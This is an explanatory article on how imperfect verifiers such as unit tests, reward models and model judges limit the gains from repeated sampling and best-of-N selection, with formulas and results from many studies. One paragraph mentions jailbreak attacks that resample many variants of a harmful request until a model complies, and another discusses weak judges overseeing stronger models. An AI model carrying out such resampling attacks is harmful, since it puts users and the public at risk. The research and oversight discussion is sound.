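# Imperfect verifiers as a limit on repeated sampling and search

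## Background: drawing many answers and letting a checker choose

Repeated sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model by asking it the same question many times and using a checker to choose which reply to keep. In the standard case, writing code, a user describes a short Python function in English and the model writes 100 versions. A script then runs each version against a suite of unit tests, which check that a given input produces the expected output, and the user receives a version that passes. The versions differ because the model picks each word partly at random, so a few may be right even when most are not.

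Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran this experiment with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on a set of 164 hand-written problems named HumanEval. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem and the researchers used the unit tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability under the model, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, which is 33 percentage points lower.

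The 77.5% comes from using the same tests to pick a program and to grade it, so any program that passed selection was certain to pass grading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the figure as what an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests would achieve.

Codex is long out of date, but developers still draw many answers and let a checker choose. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and 82.0% in a "high compute" setting. To get the higher score, the company drew several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

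### Terms

The generator is the model that produces the candidates. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a language model acting as judge, a proof checker or a person. Most verifiers look at the finished answer, but some score the steps that lead to it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses this division to organize the field. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer to the question as formally stated. Proof checkers are the usual example. Unit tests and model judges accept some wrong answers, which makes them imperfect verifiers, a term used in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024).

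Suppose the generator writes 100 programs for one programming task, and 20 of them are correct. The test suite accepts 19 of the 20 correct programs and 8 of the 80 wrong ones.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate (p) | Probability that one sample is correct on the task | about 20% |
| Coverage, or pass@N | Probability that at least one of N samples is correct | 67% for N = 5 |
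| True positive rate | Share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts | 19 of 20, or 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 19 of 27, or 70% |

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Here the false positive rate is 10%, but 30% of accepted programs are wrong. That share depends on the generator as well as the tests, because when the generator writes more wrong programs, more of them pass.

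A low true positive rate does less harm. If the tests reject a good program, the generator can write another, and Stroebl and colleagues treat such misses as the smaller problem for that reason. (A verifier could in principle reject every correct solution to some task. They doubt that this comes up much in practice.)

There are several ways to choose one answer from many candidates. Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts, so in the example the user gets whichever of the 27 accepted programs comes first. Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest verifier score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) drew 100 solutions to each problem, used a separately trained model to estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the top one. Majority voting needs no verifier. If 12 of 30 samples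 end in "42", 7 end in "40" and the rest are spread across other answers, the system returns 42. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for step-by-step reasoning, based on the intuition that a hard problem has many routes to its correct answer. Majority voting suits questions with short answers that can match exactly, but it is harder to apply to programs because two correct ones rarely match line for line.

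### How coverage grows

On a single task the arithmetic is short. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved at very different rates. The solve rate p was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for unscrambling a string that had been scrambled in groups of three. By the formula, coverage on the second problem is 84% at 10 samples and nearly 100% at 100. On the third, it is 5% at 10 samples, 39% at 100, and 99% at 1,000. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples, and at p = 0.005 it halves roughly every 138 samples.

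Independence is a fair assumption for repeated draws from one model with one prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked it on five sessions of 256 samples per problem and found that the solve rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. They estimated the correlation at about 0.0007.

(Measuring coverage takes some care. Plugging an estimated solve rate into the formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the c correct ones, and computed the fraction of all possible subsets of size k that contain at least one of them. That is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Most later work uses the same estimator.)

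Averages over a whole benchmark climb much more slowly than the formula for one task suggests. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on sets of mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems, and up to 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. On SWE-bench Lite the share of issues that at least one attempt solved went from 15.9% to 56%, when the best system of the day solved 43% in one attempt. A very small model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. Over several orders of magnitude, coverage often rose by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in samples. The curve that fitted best was

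−log(coverage) ≈ a · N^(−b),

with constants a and b for each model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula amounts to a power law for the failures. The fit was loose in places, especially for one of the models on formal proofs.

The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, but the average can fall as a power law because problems vary widely in difficulty. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at solve rates of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. One sample per task solves 14% of them, ten samples solve 36%, 100 solve 61% and 1,000 solve 85%. Each tenfold increase solves nearly all the remaining tasks in one tier and some in the next. If every task had the same average solve rate of 0.14, ten samples would solve 78% of them and 100 would solve nearly all.

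Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made this exact in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using samples that Brown and colleagues had released, they first confirmed that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially. They then proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of solve rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. After N samples, the unsolved problems are roughly those with a solve rate below 1/N, and with that density their share shrinks like N^(−b). Halving the failures under a power law therefore requires 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many if b is 0.5 and 16 times as many if b is 0.25.

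The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in experiments on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many variants of a harmful request until the model complies. The average success rate of attacks on this model rose faster than any power law would predict, because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget and there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise.

The effect is large on real benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, points out that coverage at ten samples would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More samples don't help at all on a task with a solve rate of exactly zero. Models of the older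 Pythia family had zero coverage on the competitive programming set after 10,000 samples per problem.

### What people hoped to get from it

The curves kept rising, even if slowly, which raised the hope that a weak model with enough tries could match a strong one. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues in at least one of five attempts, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% in single attempts, for $39. The benchmark's own tests identified the successes. A related hope in AI safety is that a weak judge could supervise a strong model by selecting among its outputs, if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight research as the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*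 (2026) uses weaker language models to judge stronger ones, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) pools the scores of many weak verifiers to pick among a model's samples. In both cases, the result depends heavily on how often the checker is wrong, because extra samples include extra wrong answers that it could mistake for right ones.

### Coverage counts answers that somebody still has to recognise

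On MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Iyengar reports that majority voting over the same samples stays near 43%. Brown and colleagues, who drew the samples, also tried a reward model, both for best-of-N selection and to weight the votes. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement from any of their selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

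The researchers computed the 98% by comparing every sample with the answer key, and a user who had the key would not need the model. Brown and colleagues also note that any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples, as would the typing monkeys their title alludes to. Coverage is therefore an upper bound on what a system could deliver, reached only if something picks out the right answer every time.

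To find out whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no checker could tell from the rest, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them, even on problems the model seldom got right, so a good verifier could use it to recognize correct answers.

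The gap appears with more than one model and benchmark. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used a learned verifier on a hard set of geometry problems. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured a similar gap with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

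| Generator and benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample | Selected answer | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | about 43% (majority vote) | 98% | Iyengar |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% (majority vote) | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% (majority vote) | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
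| 1B model, GSM8K | 32 | 21% | 46% (majority vote) | 77% | *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* |

Voting helps in every row, but it stops helping once the most common answer is clear, because on many problems that answer is wrong and more draws won't change the vote. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats coverage and the ability to identify the right candidate as separate resources, with sampling supplying only coverage. The ability to identify the right candidate has to come from another source of information, such as running the code or checking the proof.

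*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* gives some idea of how accurate a verifier has to be, because it tests best-of-32 selection with a perfect verifier and then deliberately adds errors. With every verdict correct, selection reached 77.2% accuracy, equal to the coverage. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% that the model managed with a single sample. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the right format measured a real property of each response, but selecting by it gave 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

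## How wrong acceptances limit accuracy under pass/fail checking

On a single task, three numbers determine how much harm wrong verdicts do: the solve rate p, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. Each candidate is correct and passes the check with probability tp, or is wrong and passes anyway with probability f(1 − p). Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the generator tries again. Write a for the chance that a candidate is correct and passes, and s for the chance that it passes at all:

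a = tp

s = tp + f(1 − p)

Under rejection sampling, the user gets a correct answer from the first draw with probability a. The second draw supplies it with probability (1 − s)a, because the verifier must first have rejected draw one, and the third with probability (1 − s)²a. Adding up N terms of this series gives

success after N samples = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N candidates first and then picks at random among those that passed. Picking this way is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first one that passed, so the same formula must apply to both systems. If no candidate passes, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure in the formula.

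The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one candidate passes, and like coverage it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the precision, which does not depend on N. The success rate therefore approaches the precision but cannot exceed it, because more samples raise the chance that the user gets an answer without changing the chance that a returned answer is right.

If a task has p = 0.1 and the verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), then s is 0.145 and the precision is 0.69. After 10 samples, success is about 55% and coverage is 65%. After 30, success is 68% and coverage is 96%. More samples can't raise success above 69%, so resampling can't match a stronger model that gets this task right 70% of the time in one attempt. More generally, Stroebl and colleagues state that a weak model can't catch up by resampling if a strong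 model's accuracy on one sample exceeds the weak model's precision.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

The precision is easier to read as odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of a right one against a wrong one are

(p / (1 − p)) · (t / f),

which is Bayes' rule. The generator supplies the starting odds and the verifier multiplies them by t/f. With t = 1 and f = 0.05 the multiplier is 20. That is plenty when the starting odds are even, but not when they are 1 to 99. This table gives the limit on success for several solve rates, with t = 1 throughout.

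| Solve rate p | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

When 1% of samples are correct (p = 0.01), cutting the fraction of wrong samples that the checker accepts (f) from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the accuracy limit from 17% to 91%. When p is small and f equals p, the limit is about 50%.

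The tasks that a larger sampling budget makes solvable are the hard ones. Those added by going from 100 to 1,000 samples mostly have solve rates between 0.001 and 0.01. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, success on these tasks is capped at between 9% and 50%, depending on the solve rate. Getting most of the value from N samples requires a verifier with a false positive rate well below 1/N.

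Wrong acceptances reduce accuracy only slightly when there are few samples. Iyengar proves that the shortfall against a verifier with the same t and no wrong acceptances is at most N·f, or N times the average f over a set of tasks. The two verifiers can lead to different answers only if some wrong candidate passes, and the expected number of wrong candidates that pass is at most N·f. With f = 0.001, ten samples lose at most one percentage point, and 100 samples lose at most ten. The bound is loose when N·f is large. In the example with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, it allows a loss of 50 points at ten samples, but the actual loss is 11. A trial with a handful of samples per task can therefore make a verifier look nearly perfect even if it will hold accuracy to a low level with a hundred times as many samples.

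Two experiments roughly test the formula. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* includes a case where the researcher flipped half of all verdicts at random. Correct and wrong answers then pass equally often, so t equals f, the multiplier is 1, and the formula predicts that selection does not improve accuracy. Best-of-32 scored 21.1%, compared with 20.9% for a single sample.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the limit on 144 generator-verifier pairs of language models over nine benchmarks. Each generator answered up to ten times, stopping when the verifier approved an answer. If the verifier approved none, the system kept the last one. The researchers predicted each pair's improvement as precision minus the generator's accuracy on one sample. The predictions correlated with the measured improvements, and considerably more strongly at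 ten attempts than at three, as expected if accuracy approaches the limit as attempts increase.

### Why missed correct answers usually matter less

Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones. With f = 0 the precision is 1, and success becomes 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which is the coverage formula with tp in place of p. At p = 0.1, the system needs 21 samples to get as far as a perfect verifier gets in 10. The user pays about twice as much and ends up in the same place. More draws can't repair a false positive in this way, because the process ends as soon as a wrong answer passes, and every further draw is another opportunity for that to happen. (Checking the same answer again is another matter. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority of independent checks on one answer drives the error down, and notes that sampling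 different answers does not have this effect.)

When f is above zero, misses lower the limit because the odds depend on the ratio t/f. Halving t lowers the limit as much as doubling f, and in the running example either change takes it from 69% to 53%. But if a verifier accepts at least half of the correct answers, its misses can at most halve the odds, whereas f can easily differ a hundredfold between a careless check and a careful one. So it's often worth giving up some t for a much lower f. If a stricter check accepts half of the correct answers and only 0.5% of the wrong ones, the limit rises from 69% to 92%, although the stricter check delivers fewer correct answers until the budget reaches 24 samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gives the same advice for large sample counts, where a verifier can miss correct answers as long as its acceptances are reliable.

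With a single sample, no other answer can replace a rejected one. Success at N = 1 is tp, so any check that rejects some correct answers lowers the number of correct submissions. Iyengar measured this on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to judge patches from a coding agent. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of issues, and submitting only the patches the judge approved resolved 25.1%.

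The argument that false rejections only increase the number of samples needed also assumes that t is above zero on every task. Verifiers that reject every correct solution to a task are common when a language model writes them, although Stroebl and colleagues expected them to be rare. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write executable verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on hidden valid and invalid solutions. The average true positive rate ranged from 21% to 70% across models. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong.

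In one case, the model wrote a verifier for a task that involved handling a customer's request about a credit card. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used the look-up, so the verifier rejected them all. The model's own trial solution didn't use the look-up, so it didn't reveal the mistake, and the model submitted the verifier before any correct solution had passed it.

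The same average t of 67% can therefore have very different effects. If the verifier accepts two thirds of correct answers on every task, the system needs 50% more samples. If it accepts every correct answer on two thirds of tasks and none on the rest, the system can't solve the remaining third, however many samples it draws. On those tasks it usually returns no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

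### Mixed tasks: what happens after the easy ones are solved

On a single task, an answer accepted on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Across a set of tasks, answers accepted on later draws are less likely to be right, because the easy tasks finish early and only the hard ones remain.

In this example benchmark, each draw from the generator is correct with probability p = 0.5 on half of the tasks and is never correct on the other half (p = 0). The verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.05 on every task. The system stops on each task when an answer passes or after N draws. The last column gives the net gain per 100 tasks, counting +1 for each correct submission, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for no answer.

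| Largest number of draws N | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 71% | 87% | +21 |
| 2 | 37% | 7% | 56% | 85% | +30 |
| 4 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 80% | +34 |
| 10 | 48% | 22% | 30% | 68% | +25 |
| 20 | 48% | 34% | 18% | 58% | +13 |
| No limit | 48% | 52% | 0% | 48% | −5 |

Nearly all the correct submissions come from the first four or five draws. Wrong submissions continue to accumulate, because each further draw on an impossible task has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the check. By the 46th draw, the net gain is negative.

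The verifier rejects 47.5% of the candidates on a solvable task and 95% on an impossible one, so each rejection doubles the odds that the task is impossible. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 8 to 1 after three rejections, when an answer that passes on the fourth draw is still right 54% of the time. After four rejections the odds are 16 to 1, and an answer that passes on the fifth draw is right only 38% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after four draws.

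Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that if all solve rates for a task are equally likely beforehand and only one of N attempts passes, the expected chance that the accepted answer is wrong rises strictly with N. To measure this effect, they had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier compared the final answers with the answer key. Mathematicians with doctorates then read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from.

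On problems where one of the first two attempts passed and the other failed, 28% of the accepted solutions were judged wrong. The share was 35% where the first success came at attempt three or four, and 49% where it came at attempts five to eight. "Wrong" includes solutions that reached the right final answer by unsound reasoning, which explains why the shares are so high for a verifier that has the answer key. Two language models that judged larger samples found fewer errors, but the share they judged wrong also rose across the three groups. Harder problems have lower solve rates and may also lead to more convincing errors, and the experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

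The same thing happens to a system that searches for new results. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model a loop in which an AI system generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the system retrains on those that pass. New genuine discoveries get rarer as the easy ones run out, while wrong candidates stay as common as before, so a false positive rate that was low enough early on becomes too high. They call this a contamination trap. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong and 1% are genuine and new. Then genuine finds outnumber false ones as long as f stays below 2% (with t = 1). When new finds become a hundred times rarer, f has to be below 0.02%.

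### When wrong answers have a price

Suppose a correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points. Even if sampling took no compute, another draw would raise the expected score only when an answer that passes on that draw would be right with probability above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4. In the mixed example, the best limit is four draws at c = 1, three at c = 2 and one at c = 5. At c = 7, it's better not to attempt the tasks, because even the first draw loses points on average.

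Stroebl and colleagues built the general version of this model, which includes easy and hard tasks and updates its estimate of a task's difficulty after each rejection. They set its parameters to values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta, on programming problems. In this setup, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the best limit is three draws if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2, and zero if it is 10. Their measurements on real samples also peak at small numbers of attempts.

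(The "false positive rate" that they describe as rising with the number of attempts is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their model f itself stays fixed.)

Mixed difficulty is essential to this result. On a single task with a known solve rate, the net gain after N draws is

((a − c·f(1 − p)) / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The sign of the first factor doesn't depend on N, so the gain either always rises or always falls as N grows. If drawing samples carries no penalty, the best number for such a task is either zero or as many as possible. The gain peaks at an intermediate number when some tasks are worth attempting, others are not, and only failed attempts can distinguish them.

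People often run three different claims together under the heading that "more sampling stops helping":

- Accuracy, meaning the share of all tasks that end with a correct answer, levels off below coverage. This needs only a false positive rate above zero, and it holds on a single task. Under pass/fail checking, accuracy never actually falls.
- Precision falls as the budget grows. This needs tasks of different difficulty.
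- Net value falls. This needs tasks of different difficulty and a cost for wrong answers that is high enough to make the hardest tasks a losing bet.

In the two-group model for Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer has to cost about 0.6 before the net value falls at all. Below that, even the hard tasks pay on average, and it makes sense to keep drawing until something passes. (A verifier that ranks answers by score, and doesn't just pass or fail them, can make accuracy itself fall.)

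### How well the assumptions hold

The formula treats the draws on one task as independent. Bay and Yearick's check of repeated sampling, described earlier, supports this for one model and one prompt. Iyengar warns that duplicated or nearly duplicated answers could bias the predictions, especially for large N. Duplicates from fresh draws should not cause bias, because p and f already reflect how often the generator repeats itself. The problem arises when one draw influences the next. If the generator sees which test its last program failed and revises the program to pass that test, p may well rise from one attempt to the next, but f may rise too.

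The formula also takes t and f as fixed for each task, but people usually estimate them as averages over a benchmark, which can make the limit look too high or too low. Using the average solve rate overstates the limit, because the limit is a concave function of p. In the mixed example, the average p of 0.25 gives a limit of 87%, but the true limit is 48%. An evaluator who pools all the accepted answers from one round of checking also gets 87%, which is a reason for caution about the method of Lu and colleagues. Their correlations show that the predictions put pairs of models in roughly the right order, but not that the predicted improvements are the right size.

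Averaging f across tasks has the opposite effect and understates the limit. Suppose p is 0.01 on every task, half of the tasks have f = 0.05, and the other half have a flawless check. The average f is 0.025, which would give a limit of 29%. The true limit is 58%, because success on the tasks with a flawless check rises to 100%.

Real test suites look somewhat like this second case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from the CodeContests benchmark against the small public tests that come with each problem, and used the full test suites to determine which were correct. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but accepted a great many on a minority of them.

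When tasks differ this much, accuracy levels off slowly. If f is at least f₀ on every task, and t is no smaller than f₀, the remaining gap to the limit shrinks at least as fast as (1 − f₀)^N, so nearly all the improvement comes within a few multiples of 1/f₀ samples. If f comes arbitrarily close to zero on some tasks, Iyengar can guarantee only that the gap shrinks like a power of N. In the example where half the tasks have flawless checks, success is 9% at 10 samples, 40% at 100 and 58% at 500. Nearly all of the rise after 100 samples comes from those tasks, because success on the others levelled off at 17% well before then. Overall accuracy can therefore still be rising at 100 samples even though the verifier's errors have already stopped improvement on a large group of tasks.

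## Unit tests as verifiers of generated code

Two programs that give the same output for every input in a test suite get the same verdict, even if one of them is wrong on other inputs. Code is convenient for measuring the limit derived in the last section because researchers can check the verdicts of a short suite against those of a much longer one.

### How a wrong program passes

The task in HumanEval/30 is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early open model for code, wrote a function that picks out the positive numbers and then converts each to an integer. The benchmark's tests for this task contain only integers, so the function passes even though it would change 2.5 to 2.

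In HumanEval/6, a program must find how deeply each group of brackets is nested in a string of groups separated by spaces. A program written by Code Llama 7B passes all the original tests but wrongly returns a list containing a single zero for an empty string, which has no groups to measure.

Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed the standard tests but failed a longer suite. Some had plain logic errors. One program that should sort number words drops repeats, so it returns "one three" for "three one three". Another builds a long string piece by piece and times out on large inputs. A few failures are arguable. For example, HumanEval/149 doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, and one program raises an error where the longer suite requires it to return an empty list.

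The problem is older than language models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, follow it through more than a decade of research on software that searches for a code change, or patch, to make failing tests pass. For two of these systems, SPR and Prophet, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the system stopped at an early passing patch, a larger search space led it to fewer correct repairs. (In one early setup for repairing PHP, the interpreter that the system had just patched also took part in judging its own tests.)

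Better filtering didn't always help much either, since a filter can't supply a correct patch that the search never finds. Opad, which checks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches in one evaluation, but with it SPR correctly repaired only one more bug.

### What unlimited sampling can reach

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often passing programs are wrong using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. The EvalPlus project created the added tests by having a model write new inputs, mutating those inputs to get more, filtering out invalid ones and running a reference program to get the expected outputs. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light,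 a weak model from Cohere, they drew 1,000 on HumanEval+ because so few of its programs passed.

These samples give an estimate of precision for each model and task. Precision averaged over tasks is the accuracy that rejection sampling approaches as the sampling budget goes to infinity. On both benchmarks, this limit rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy across several model families. In many cases, a weaker model's limit was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so no sampling budget would let that model match GPT-4o.

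Most of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks.

Some tasks had no accepted program, so the researchers could not estimate precision for them. Instead, they computed bounds by counting every such task first as a success and then as a failure. For Command Light, these tasks were still a substantial share after 1,000 samples, so its limit is uncertain.

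The measured gap also depends on the assumption that the extended tests are right. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if those tests also miss errors, the true gap is larger than the measured one. But the extended tests can also be too strict, as HumanEval/149 suggests, which makes the measured gap too large. The researchers did remove 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, since that pattern points to a broken test.

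### Putting a price on wrong programs

The same samples show how many attempts are worth making when wrong programs carry a penalty. Stroebl and colleagues tested this with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. For each HumanEval task, they shuffled a model's 200 samples 1,000 times and went through them in order until one passed the unit tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and no answer scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though there was no penalty for drawing more samples.

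At lower costs, many more attempts are worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command families than for Llama 3.1 70B. As attempts increase, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises slowly for those families but steeply for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers could find no intuitive reason for this difference. One possibility is that a strong model solves most tasks in a try or two, leaving only tasks it almost never solves, while a weak model has many tasks between these extremes, for which a program accepted late is still fairly likely to be correct.

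How much harm a bug does depends on how the code is used. In security-critical software, the harm may far outweigh the value of a correct program, while in a throwaway script it may be very small. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate the ratio of harm to value for any real deployment.

They also checked whether wrong programs that pass the standard tests are worse in other ways. They asked models to follow a style rule, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line, and drew 50 samples per task for each rule. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the standard tests followed the rule less often than programs that also passed the extended tests. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, because wrong programs are more common on hard tasks, where style rules may also be harder to follow.

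The experiments cover short Python functions and one prompt format for each benchmark. The models may also have seen the standard tests in training, which would make those tests easier to pass without solving the task. The researchers dropped the tasks on which the tests rejected a correct program, so the remaining tests never made that error, whereas tests in ordinary use sometimes do.

### Stronger models fool the tests more often, yet their accepted programs are better

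Iyengar used the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released to measure the false positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that the original tests accept. More capable generators have a higher f. On HumanEval, f ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the rank correlation between ability and f is 0.97 across 17 models. The correlation on MBPP is 0.95 across ten models, and f follows the same ordering on the public tests of CodeContests.

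Stroebl and colleagues' result looks like the opposite of this because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many correct programs the model writes. The table below pairs Iyengar's two extreme values of f with invented but plausible solve rates. Each model writes 2,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
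|---|---|---|
| Solve rate p | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate f | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| Correct programs, all accepted | 200 | 1,700 |
| Wrong programs | 1,800 | 300 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 27 | 93 |
| Precision | 88% | 95% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it writes so few of them that they make up a smaller share of its accepted programs. By Bayes' rule, passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak model and by only 3 for the strong one, but those odds start at 1 to 9 for the weak model and almost 6 to 1 for the strong one. The strong model's accepted programs would be wrong more often than the weak model's only if its f exceeded 0.76.

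A likely reason for the rise in f is that strong models make subtler mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often crashes or solves the wrong problem, and almost any test catches that. A strong model's wrong program may fail only on a specific input, such as an empty list, which the tests may not include.

A false positive rate measured with one generator therefore can't be applied to a better one. Someone who measured f = 0.015 with the weak model and then switched to the strong one would expect 0.3% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the real figure is 5%.

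The error matters even more on the tasks where people most want to draw many samples. If a model solves a task once in 100 tries, f = 0.015 would cap success at 40%, and f = 0.31 would cap it at 3%. (These are averages over tasks, so the limit on a particular task could be much higher or lower.)

### Varying the strength of the tests

The comparison between models varies the generator and keeps the tests fixed. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) instead varies the tests and keeps one generator, Qwen3-8B. It uses 28 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, chosen because Qwen3-8B solved them sometimes but less than 70% of the time.

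They then compared seven verifiers. The weakest accepts every program. Three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The other three are the contest's public tests, its private tests, and both sets together. A program counted as correct if it passed both sets.

To build the artificial verifiers, the researchers drew 512 programs per problem from the model and used the full tests to separate the correct programs from the wrong ones. The model then wrote extra test inputs, and the researchers kept only those on which all the correct programs gave the same output. They recorded which wrong programs each test caught, then picked a subset of tests that together caught about the intended share of them. The artificial verifiers therefore differ in f but accept essentially all the correct programs.

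Drawing more samples and filtering them improved the results mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts. A verifier that rejects 75% of wrong programs multiplies the odds of choosing a correct one by only 4. This limits accuracy to 57% on a problem that Qwen3-8B solves 25% of the time, and to about 7% on one that it solves 1.8% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

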